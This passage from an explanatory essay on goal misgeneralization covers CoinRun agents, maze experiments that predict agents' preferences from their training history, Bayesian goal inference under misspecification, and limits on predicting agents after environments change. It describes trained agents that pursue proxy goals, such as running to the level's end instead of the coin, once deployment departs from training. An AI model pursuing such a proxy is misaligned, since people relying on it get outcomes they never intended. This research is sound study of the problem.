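Training does not decide which concept an agent learns because a policy can lose at most one point on a distinguishing level and loses nothing on the others. Suppose that one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, that training stops within 0.01 of the best score, that 90% of later levels are distinguishing, and that *C* is 0.5. A policy that pursues the proxy then loses an average of at most 0.001 points per level in training, well within the 0.01 margin, but more than 0.45 afterwards.

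This theorem, like the lemma by Friedl and colleagues, shows that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. The margin by which training falls short of the best score depends on the algorithm and on how long it runs. In the CoinRun runs with a few moved coins, a loss of less than 1% of the reward was enough to change most of the behavior, so training there evidently got closer to the best score than that.

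In a second theorem in the same paper, the fixed training distribution is replaced by an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. The agent trains to keep this worst case small. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner until the agent's behavior changes. Any policy within ε of optimal on this objective also scores within ε of the best possible on the intended goal, whatever mix of the available levels it later encounters. The guarantee holds only if designers can generate levels that distinguish the two goals and reward the agent correctly on them. In the paper's experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but still sometimes produced agents that pursued the proxy.

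### How training history shapes preferences

Feedback leaves the choice of concept open, so Brown and Young tested whether inductive bias determines it in a regular way. They trained many agents, varying only what they trained on. Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid containing one goal object with a color (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent earns one point for reaching the object and loses a tenth of a point for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of color and shape. They then trained copies of each agent further, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. The main analysis covers all 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

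They tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. Some of the objects had a color (green) or a shape (a circle or a hollow diamond) that had never been part of a goal. The 24 possible objects make 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Training on one goal at a time does not constrain how an agent chooses between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent. To test for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo method from chess ratings. The difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent should choose one over the other. If an agent picks a red cross over a blue ring 73% of the time, and the blue ring over a black plus 73% of the time, it should pick the red cross over the black plus about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an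 agent with circular preferences.

Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were largely coherent. The percentage is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, which includes 190 that trained on further combinations, some with a distractor object in the maze. The scores do not show why an agent ranks the objects as it does, so Brown and Young looked at the training goals.

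Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited the preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

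They built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict these preferences from the training history alone. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each color and shape, in place of the 4.8 million weights of the real network. The value of an object depends on the numbers for its features, and a more valuable object is more likely to attract the agent. The model then simulates training on each goal in turn by adjusting the ten numbers until the goal reaches a fixed target value. In the simplest case, where every feature counts equally and none affects another, the rule for a goal with two features is:

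new number = old number + (target − current value of the goal) / 2

The rule applies only to the goal's own two features. With a target of 1.4, which is close to the one that Brown and Young's fit implies, and with all numbers starting at zero, the results are:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
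| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 0.70 when the second stage begins, because it is red. The second stage adds the missing 0.70, split equally between "red" and "cross". "Cross" ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, "red" gains value, and "diamond" does not change. Training on a blue diamond and a red cross, in either order, would leave all four features at 0.70.

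The full model also allows some features to count for more than others, and training on one feature to change the value of another. This takes 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases, or 79.03% after Brown and Young removed the outcome in which an agent reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its error was almost the same for agents they held out. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 77.28% and 71.69%. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did nearly as well as the full model, at 87.10% and 78.58%. So in these mazes, an agent's earlier training strongly affects which object it prefers, and the order of training matters in particular cases but contributes little overall.

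This gives some support to the commenter who thought that the order of learning might matter more than simplicity. If an agent can already reach the reward by using one feature, a new feature helps it little, so it learns less about the new one. Animal psychologists call a similar effect blocking, and Brown and Young drew on a standard model of animal conditioning for their own model.

### Color or shape

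Brown and Young found that shape tends to influence what an agent pursues more than color does. Four years earlier, Langosco and colleagues seemed to have found the opposite. In their second maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The gem matched the original goal in color but not shape, so the agent appeared to have learned "yellow" rather than "line".

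Brown and Young cite earlier evidence that convolutional networks, which process images by scanning them with small filters, tend to classify by shape. But the 2022 agent also had a convolutional network, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the 2022 experiment. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half of the time and gems about 20% of the time. The agent's apparent preference for yellow gems may therefore partly reflect a failure to detect red lines. The simplified version used a small maze and new objects that stayed visible and had pure colors.

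The first agent Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most preferred the gem, but several had no preference, although they navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

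An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent needs only one of them to find a yellow line. Suppose it relies on the green grid and the background is black. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it cannot see the line, so it goes to the gem and appears to care about color. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the line, which looks exactly like the yellow line it trained on, and appears to care about shape. The agent uses the same concept in both cases, but it fits a different human description depending on which objects it meets.

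This account is incomplete. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line explained a little over half of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. If the account were complete, the first choice would almost determine the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

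Color encoding suggests one reason why the two studies disagree. Yellow overlaps with red in the red grid, whereas Brown and Young's red and blue each have a grid of their own. The particular shapes probably matter too. Brown and Young's fitted model gives each feature a strength, and for the features of their training goals the strengths are:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
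| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes ranked above every color, but the diamond ranked below both blue and red. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, whereas one trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses. Black was the weakest color, probably because the maze walls were also black. The finding that shape outweighs color is therefore an average over the objects Brown and Young chose, and a faint diagonal line may be a weaker shape than any of theirs. The studies also used different networks and differed in how varied the mazes looked. Neither team tested the other's objects in its own maze, so the relative importance of these causes is unknown.

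Chance adds to the difficulty. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed. They trained many related agents, so random differences tend to average out, but we can't tell how far any one agent's preferences would persist if it were retrained with a different seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Exactly one of them was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

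## Why do human goal labels fit an agent's training behavior so well?

A label such as "seeks the coin" usually names the outcome that the designers rewarded, and training adjusts the agent until it achieves that outcome on nearly every training level. The label therefore fits a successfully trained agent's behavior in training whichever concept the agent acts on, so a good fit is poor evidence about which concept that is.

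People also tend to draw their labels from their own understanding of the task. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which nine people thought aloud about videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake, a small grid with holes in the ice. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent trained only to reach the exit avoids holes too, and both descriptions fit the videos. The study was small and exploratory, and Hilpert and colleagues suspect that the human-like figure on the screen and a question about the agent's brain encouraged human-like descriptions.

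### Bayes' rule for goals

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated goal inference as a problem of probability. Since several reward functions usually fit the same behavior, they argued that an observer should spread belief over them instead of picking one. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate goal before any evidence, and then updates it with Bayes' rule:

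P(*G* | *D*) = P(*D* | *G*) × P(*G*) / P(*D*)

Here *D* is the observed behavior and *G* is one candidate goal. The likelihood, P(*D* | *G*), is the probability that an agent with goal *G* would behave this way. P(*D*) is the sum of P(*D* | *G*) × P(*G*) over all the goals the observer considers, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities, P(*G* | *D*), add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable if it made the observed behavior more likely than the other candidates did on average.

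To calculate a likelihood, the observer needs a behavior model, an assumption about how an agent with a given goal acts. If the model assumes that the agent always takes the best action, a single slip rules out the true goal. The usual choice is noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

P(*a* | *s*, *G*) = exp(β *Q*_G(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(β *Q*_G(*s*, *b*))

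*Q*_G(*s*, *a*) is the future reward under goal *G* that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts in the best way afterwards. The sum runs over all actions available in that situation. The noise parameter β controls how reliably the agent picks the better actions. If two actions are available, with *Q*_G values of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3.

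Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent's way of choosing doesn't change over time and depends only on the current situation. The likelihood of a whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. Dividing the posterior of one goal by that of another removes P(*D*):

P(*G*₁ | *D*) / P(*G*₂ | *D*) = P(*G*₁) / P(*G*₂) × Π_i [ P(*a*_i | *s*_i, *G*₁) / P(*a*_i | *s*_i, *G*₂) ]

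Let *G*₁ be reaching the coin and *G*₂ be reaching the right-hand end. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the character achieves both at practically the same moment, so the two goals reward the same situations. Every action then has the same value under both goals and, for any β, the same probability. Even a mistake, such as jumping into the lava, is equally unlikely under both. Every ratio in the product therefore equals 1, and the odds between the two goals stay at their prior value however many levels the observer watches.

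The prior can still matter here, even with a lot of data. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an introduction to Bayesian statistics, gives the conditions for a standard theorem that the prior stops mattering once there is enough data. The theorem concerns a single unknown number, and one condition is that any value clearly different from the true one must fit worse by at least some fixed amount per observation. The analogous condition fails here because "seeks the end" differs clearly from "seeks the coin" but fits the training data just as well.

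### Ten levels and two observers

Suppose two people, Ruth and Karl, watch an agent that in fact seeks the right-hand end. Ruth considers two descriptions, "seeks the coin" and "wanders". Karl considers those two and "seeks the end". Each starts by giving their own candidates equal probability. On each ordinary level, the path they observe has probability 0.95 if the agent seeks the coin, 0.95 if it seeks the end, and 0.5 if it wanders. The numbers are invented.

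After ten levels, the likelihood is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, for each of the two purposeful goals and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for wandering. Ruth's posterior for the coin is 0.599 / (0.599 + 0.001), or about 99.8%. Karl divides by a sum that includes 0.599 twice, so he gives the coin and the end just under 50% each.

| Ordinary levels watched | Ruth: seeks the coin | Karl: seeks the coin | Karl: seeks the end | Karl: wanders |
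|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 65.5% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 96.1% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% |

Ruth and Karl have both learned from the levels that the agent doesn't wander. Ruth had only one other explanation, so she shifted all the probability she took away from wandering to that one.

Now someone moves the coin, and both must predict whether the agent will go to it. Assume that an agent with either goal does what the goal requires 95% of the time, and that a wanderer goes to the coin half of the time. Ruth predicts that the agent will go to the coin with a probability of about 95%, and Karl predicts about 50%. The true probability is 5%. (The example leaves out coins that the agent hits by accident, which are common in real CoinRun levels.)

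If the agent then runs past the coin, Karl's probability for "seeks the end" rises to about 95%. Ruth is still 98.4% sure that the agent seeks the coin, because her odds of 613 to 1 fall only tenfold. After three more levels like this, she is 94% sure that the agent wanders. She has switched from one wrong description to another, although the agent has headed for the end of every level.

### Unsure, or confident and wrong

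The goal is unidentifiable for Karl because his data fits two of his hypotheses equally well. Ruth's inference is misspecified because her hypothesis space leaves out the truth. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2018) notes that the two problems are related but not the same. In this example, Karl can see his uncertainty in the numbers, while Ruth's numbers show no sign of a problem, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on her list. Her 99.8% means that the coin is a far better explanation than wandering, which is true.

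Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. In the representational kind, two reward functions differ only in ways that never affect which behavior is better, as when one is exactly double the other. In the experimental kind, two reward functions both explain everything the agent has done so far but would require different behavior in some other situation. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to the experimental kind, because the situations that separate the intended objective from the behavioral one appear only at test time.

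A label can also work well for a long time for a mathematical reason. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under the standard behavior models, including noisy rationality. They showed that this ambiguity does no harm as long as people use the inferred reward in the environment where they inferred it. They found no such guarantee for new environments. Ruth can therefore keep using her label on ordinary levels.

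Skalse and Abate also examined errors in the behavior model, which could affect Karl even though the true goal is on his list. The standard models are robust to some errors, but a slightly wrong assumption about how much the agent discounts later rewards, or about how its actions change the environment, can make the inferred reward very inaccurate.

The result of a misspecified inference also depends on what the observer happens to watch. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves, under certain conditions, that the posterior concentrates on whichever available hypotheses are closest to the truth, even if none of them is true. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability under the hypothesis. We can calculate it for Ruth's two candidates:

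| Levels watched | Distance of "seeks the coin" from the truth | Distance of "wanders" from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary levels | 0 | 0.49 |
| Levels with a moved coin | 2.65 | 0.49 |

On ordinary levels, "seeks the coin" is at distance zero from the agent's behavior, so Ruth settles on it. On levels with moved coins, "wanders" is closer. In a mixture, each label's distance is its average over the two kinds of level, weighted by their shares, and the two labels tie when about 19% of the levels have a moved coin. Below that share, Ruth becomes more certain that the agent seeks the coin as she watches more levels, even though she repeatedly sees it run past coins.

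An observer can become very confident in one of two hypotheses even when both are equally wrong, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. An ordinary result for a fair coin, 55 heads and 45 tails, gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favor of the first hypothesis. An observer who considers only wrong goals for an agent can become sure of one of them in the same way.

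### Fresh levels of the same kind

Researchers normally test a model on data held back from training. If Ruth watched the agent play 1,000 new levels from the same program, she would predict its path correctly on about 950. She would do just as well if the agent really sought the coin, because the coin would always be at the far right, as in Cobbe and colleagues' tests on new levels.

Held-out tests are good at catching overfitting, which more data can fix. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt distinguishes overfitting from what he calls mis-specification error, which can persist however much data there is. He gives the example of fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The line may fit one stretch of the curve well, and it will then also fit new points from that stretch, but points from a different stretch would have produced a different line.

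One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a sufficiently capable learner wouldn't get stuck with a straight line, because it would consider other shapes and quickly discover that a curve fits better. This is a reasonable answer for the line, since the points bend away from it a little even on a short stretch, which gives the learner a reason to look further. Ruth has no such reason, because her prediction for every ordinary level is correct, and no statistical test on those levels could reveal the problem. Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of it matches the true distribution of the observations. By this definition, Ruth's hypothesis space is well-specified for ordinary levels and becomes misspecified only when the coin moves.

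### How the noise parameter hides exceptions

Real records are seldom as uniform as Ruth's. Suppose that 2% of the levels she watches have a moved coin. Her label correctly predicts the agent's path on 95% of the ordinary levels and 5% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%, less than two percentage points lower than if no coins had been moved.

Observers rarely know in advance how reliable an agent is, so they commonly estimate the noise parameter β along with the goal. For a choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, a success rate of 95% corresponds to a β of 2.94, and a rate of 93.2% to a β of 2.62. Ruth would lower β slightly and conclude that the agent seeks coins a little more clumsily than she had thought.

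But her error rate is much higher on levels with a moved coin. In 1,000 levels, she makes about 49 wrong predictions on the 980 ordinary levels and 19 on the 20 with a moved coin. Ruth could find the pattern by sorting her errors by type of level, but she would first have to suspect that the coin's position mattered, and she has no reason to if she relies on the noise model. According to *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), the noise model can account for deviations from the best behavior that are not systematic. The agent runs past nearly every moved coin, which is a systematic deviation.

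Karl would learn much more from the same 20 levels. Each time the agent runs past a moved coin, his odds that its goal is the end of the level rather than the coin increase 19-fold, and two such levels make him more than 99% confident. A small share of exceptions barely changes an average score, but it can be enough for an observer who already has the right alternative in mind to identify the goal.

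The noise parameter β can also serve as a warning. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that infers what a person wants from demonstrations of moving a cup to a table. The robot considered three features (the movement's efficiency, the distance from the table, and the distance from a laptop) and estimated β together with the goal. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the posterior concentrated on the right goal and a high β. After a real person's imperfect demonstration, the robot inferred the right goal with a somewhat lower β.

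Bobu and colleagues then simulated a demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot did not consider. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β. When every goal fits the behavior only at a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

This check works when the demonstration looks odd under every available goal. Bobu and colleagues recognize that a robot may explain a person's behavior fairly well even when the person wants something outside its hypothesis space, and that it would then mistake misspecification for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as hypothesis spaces become richer. As a remedy, they suggest collecting much more input, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it. This remedy fails for Ruth because one of her hypotheses does explain everything on ordinary levels, so her β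 stays high and she gets no warning.

### Good predictions and wrong preferences

Steinhardt and Evans argue more generally that a model can predict behavior very well and still be wrong about preferences. Preferences are latent variables, meaning that an observer can infer them but not observe them. Fitting a model to behavior optimizes only how well it predicts that behavior. Steinhardt warns that calling a variable in such a model "the utility function" doesn't make it the person's actual utility function.

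In their main example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly on 99% of the days. A system that models the person's plan could reach 100%, but if a small error in its model makes it wrong on two days, it will score 98%. The correct explanation can therefore predict less accurately than the absurd one. But if a shortcut to the goal appeared, the system with the absurd explanation would fail badly, because it would predict that the person continues with the boring task.

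The same can happen with CoinRun. When 2% of the levels have a moved coin, "seeks the end" scores 1.8 percentage points higher than "seeks the coin". If an observer combines the correct goal with a slightly poor model of how the agent jumps, and this lowers the score by two points, then the wrong goal combined with a better model of jumping scores higher.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behavior is more detailed than this. The way a person studies, for example, might show that they are studying as part of a plan, so the correct explanation would predict the details better. They find this reasonable but cite language modeling as a reason for caution. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, but when Steinhardt and Evans wrote, models that mostly ignored this structure had predicted the next word better than models that used it. The structure mattered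 too rarely to affect the score much.

In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. They first ran a model that assumes Alice acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since an optimal agent that cared would have done it at once. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because noise now accounted for her entire record. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

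An observer can also infer the wrong goal by misjudging what an agent knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may want the coin and expect it at the right-hand end, which would also fit the training levels. This hypothesis would make the same predictions as "seeks the end" for any level where the agent fails to notice the coin.

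Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred value by whether it leads to accurate predictions across a wide range of situations, including ones that did not occur. In their joint post, he and Evans doubt that this is enough for people. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions in many situations, but it may be wrong, since he may smoke because of addiction. This worry matters less for a trained agent, because its behavioral objective is by definition the goal that best describes what it does. If the agent would always run to the right-hand end, then reaching that end is its behavioral objective.

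### Goal misgeneralization as an inference

Langosco and colleagues built this kind of inference into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. The definition uses the comparison between agents and devices that they tried on simulated paths. For each explanation of a path τ, they average over all the candidates, which are reward functions *R* for an agent and fixed rules *d* for a device, and weight each candidate by its prior η:

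p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

A policy's goal misgeneralizes if the policy earns a low reward in the new environment and, averaged over its paths there, p_agent is greater than p_device. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over behavioral objectives, where the probability of each reward function *R* given a path τ is proportional to p(τ | *R*) η(*R*). Under this definition, an agent's behavioral objective can be a probability distribution over several goals. Testing the agent on a level with a moved coin would lower the probability of "seeks the coin" and leave the odds between the end wall and the rightward direction almost unchanged.

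Orseau, McGill and Legg devised the comparison in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They discuss a thermostat as a borderline case because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Their test used an object moving through a grid with four possible goals. Their version also averages over every possible rate of mistakes, so an observer doesn't have to choose one in advance.

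Langosco and colleagues simulated a policy on their larger grid that always walks to the square where the goal was in training. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that this policy was an agent. For a policy that moved at random unless it came across a memorized route, the probability was 6.7%.

This works in a grid because we can list every square as a candidate goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small worlds of this kind. Langosco and colleagues likewise describe their definition as limited in practice, because the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments and a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

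When two goals agree on all the available data, the prior alone determines their relative probability. Giving every goal on the list the same prior probability doesn't avoid this, because the result depends on how the goals are divided. If Karl split "seeks the end" into "goes to the end wall" and "moves right", his probability for the coin after many ordinary levels would drop from a half to a third, although he had observed nothing new.

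Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for cases where an observer knows little, such as one that expects most situations to have almost no reward. Most of these priors treat the reward in each situation as independent of the others. With such a prior, the observer learns nothing from the agent's behavior on ordinary levels about the reward in situations that occur only when the coin has moved, and can predict nothing about them beyond the prior, much like Mitchell's learner without assumptions.

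Orseau and colleagues propose a simplicity prior, in which each additional bit in a goal's description halves the goal's probability. But the length of a description depends on the programming language, so Goodman's point about "green" and "grue" applies here too. A language with a short word for "coin" will give goals about coins a higher probability. Orseau and colleagues write that the influence of such a prior soon vanishes as evidence accumulates. That is true for predicting the sequence of actions in progress, but the prior always influences the choice between two goals that predict the same actions.

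Before choosing a prior, an observer also needs a list of goals to apply it to. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such list can be complete. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition to the description. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion may be stronger than prediction requires, since an observer needs to settle only the distinctions that would change the agent's behavior in situations that are likely to arise. The difference between the coin and the right-hand end is one such distinction, and Ruth, whose list had only two goals, missed it.

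A more informative prior could come from the way the agent was trained. Brown and Young's model, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, is a step in this direction for simple mazes. Someone who knows what the earlier CoinRun agents did could start with a probability of 5% for "seeks the coin" and 95% for "moves right" for a new agent with the same training. Watching it play ten ordinary levels wouldn't change those probabilities, and they would predict its behavior about correctly when the coin is moved. But we know what the earlier agents did only because researchers had tested them with the coin moved.

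## How wrong can the predictions be in new situations?

No one can test an agent in every situation it will later meet, so an observer who has seen only its training behavior needs to know roughly how often a wrong label could lead to a wrong prediction. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit if the later situations also came up in training, but not if they are new.

### How rare disagreements add up

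Suppose that the observer's label and the agent's concept disagree in a share *e* of training episodes. If the episodes are independent, the probability that *n* of them contain no disagreement is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the agent's concept disagrees with the human one in one episode in 1,000 (*e* = 0.001), an observer who watches *n* = 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no disagreement. The chance falls to 5% after 3,000 episodes and to 0.7% after 5,000. As a rule of thumb, seeing no disagreement in *n* episodes rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of *e* above about 3/*n*.

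In deployment, meaning the agent's use after training, situations usually occur with different frequencies. Let *w* be the largest factor by which any situation becomes more frequent, counting a whole episode as one situation. Every situation in the disagreement set *D* then has at most *w* times its training probability, and so does the set as a whole:

P_deploy(*D*) ≤ *w* × P_train(*D*) = *w* × *e*

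With *e* = 0.001 and *w* = 100, the two concepts disagree in at most 10% of deployment episodes. The rate reaches 10% only if the situations that become more frequent are the ones where the concepts disagree. If the change in frequency is unrelated to the disagreement, the rate stays near 0.1%.

But an observer doesn't know *e*. After 1,000 episodes without a disagreement, *e* could still be 0.003, so with *w* = 100 the limit for deployment is 30%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 30,000 such episodes.

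If a situation had zero probability in training, no *w* is large enough and there is no bound, as with moved coins in CoinRun.

It's also easy to underestimate *w*. Two levels are almost never identical, so an observer sorts them into kinds and compares how common each kind is. Someone who counts "levels with a coin" finds them equally common before and after the coin moves, and so estimates *w* as 1. The kinds have to be fine enough to separate situations where the concepts disagree from those where they agree.

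### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

These bounds treat the agent only as something that sorts situations. An agent that plans is harder to predict, because its choices depend on its beliefs about the world as well as its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far past behavior determines such an agent's choices after its environment changes.

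Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model in the form of a structural causal model. This is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables and from unobserved factors. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged. They make no claim about what is inside the system; the model only has to account for its behavior.

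The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, but tries every decision at least occasionally. Utility is a number between 0 and 1. The observer sees the decisions and their results, including the utility. Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded in an environment if its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. An agent is plausibly grounded after long training by reinforcement learning, but its world model may still be wrong about why the decisions have those effects.

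An agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer has to show that some other decision is better in every world model that fits the behavior.

In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1, and it affects the disease. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which neither the system nor the observer can tell apart. The table shows who recovers in training and who would recover, according to two different world models, if a second drug set everyone's blood pressure to level 1.

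| Kind of patient | Level in training | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | Level set to 1, model A, treatment 0 | Level set to 1, model A, treatment 1 | Level set to 1, model B, treatment 0 | Level set to 1, model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
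| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share who recover | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training results exactly, so the system could have either. With either model, it prefers treatment 1 in training. With the second drug, a system with model A still chooses treatment 1, while a system with model B switches to treatment 0. The observer can't predict the choice, even knowing that the goal is recovery.

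Patients of kinds 1 and 4 already had level 1 in training, so the drug changes nothing for them and the two models agree. Patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 never had level 1 in training, so the models can differ on them. The drug raises the share of patients at level 1 from 40% to 100%, so an observer who counted only blood pressure levels would have put *w* at 2.5. But patients of kind 2 at level 1, who never appeared in training, are now common.

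### What the theorem allows an observer to rule out

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition for weak predictability when someone fixes a variable *Z* at a value *z*. The general formula allows for whatever the agent observes before it decides. If it observes nothing, and utility *Y* is either 0 or 1, the observer can rule out decision *d*\* when some other decision *d* satisfies:

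P_d(*Z* = *z*, *Y* = 1) > P_d\*(*Z* = *z*, *Y* = 1) + P_d\*(*Z* ≠ *z*)

The left side is the lowest success rate that *d* could have after the change. It counts the successes among cases that already had the value *z* and counts all other cases as failures. The right side is the highest success rate that *d*\* could have, with all other cases counted as successes.

For the medical system, treatment 1 succeeds with between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 with between 20% and 80% (20% + 60%). Treatment 1 could therefore be as much as 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 or as much as 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

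Suppose instead that 90% of patients had level 1 in training, with the same success rates among them (100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0). Treatment 1 then succeeds at least 90% of the time after the change, and treatment 0 at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. With these success rates, the observer can make this prediction only if more than two thirds of training patients had level 1, so the new condition must have been the usual case in training, not an occasional one.

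The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If it fails for every pair of decisions, different grounded world models can fit all the behavior and lead to different choices, so no analysis of the same data could do better without extra assumptions.

The observer also has to know what the change is. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data contains. Some information about the new setting helps a little. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the system to older patients, 90% of whom have level 1 for unknown reasons, and calculate how much worse each treatment could be than the other for them.

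### Looser assumptions

Real agents won't meet these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues also calculate the limits under weaker ones. Each number in the table is the lowest possible lead of one treatment over the other. A positive number would rule out the treatment that is behind, and −1 means the behavior gives no information.

| What the observer can assume | Lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Lead of treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
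|---|---|---|
| The system predicts training results exactly; the drug sets the level to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but its predictions may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| As in the first row, but the system uses its own concept of health, which usually applies when a patient recovers | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system predicts training results exactly; 90% of new patients have level 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
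| The system predicts training results exactly; the nature of the change is unknown | −1 | −1 |

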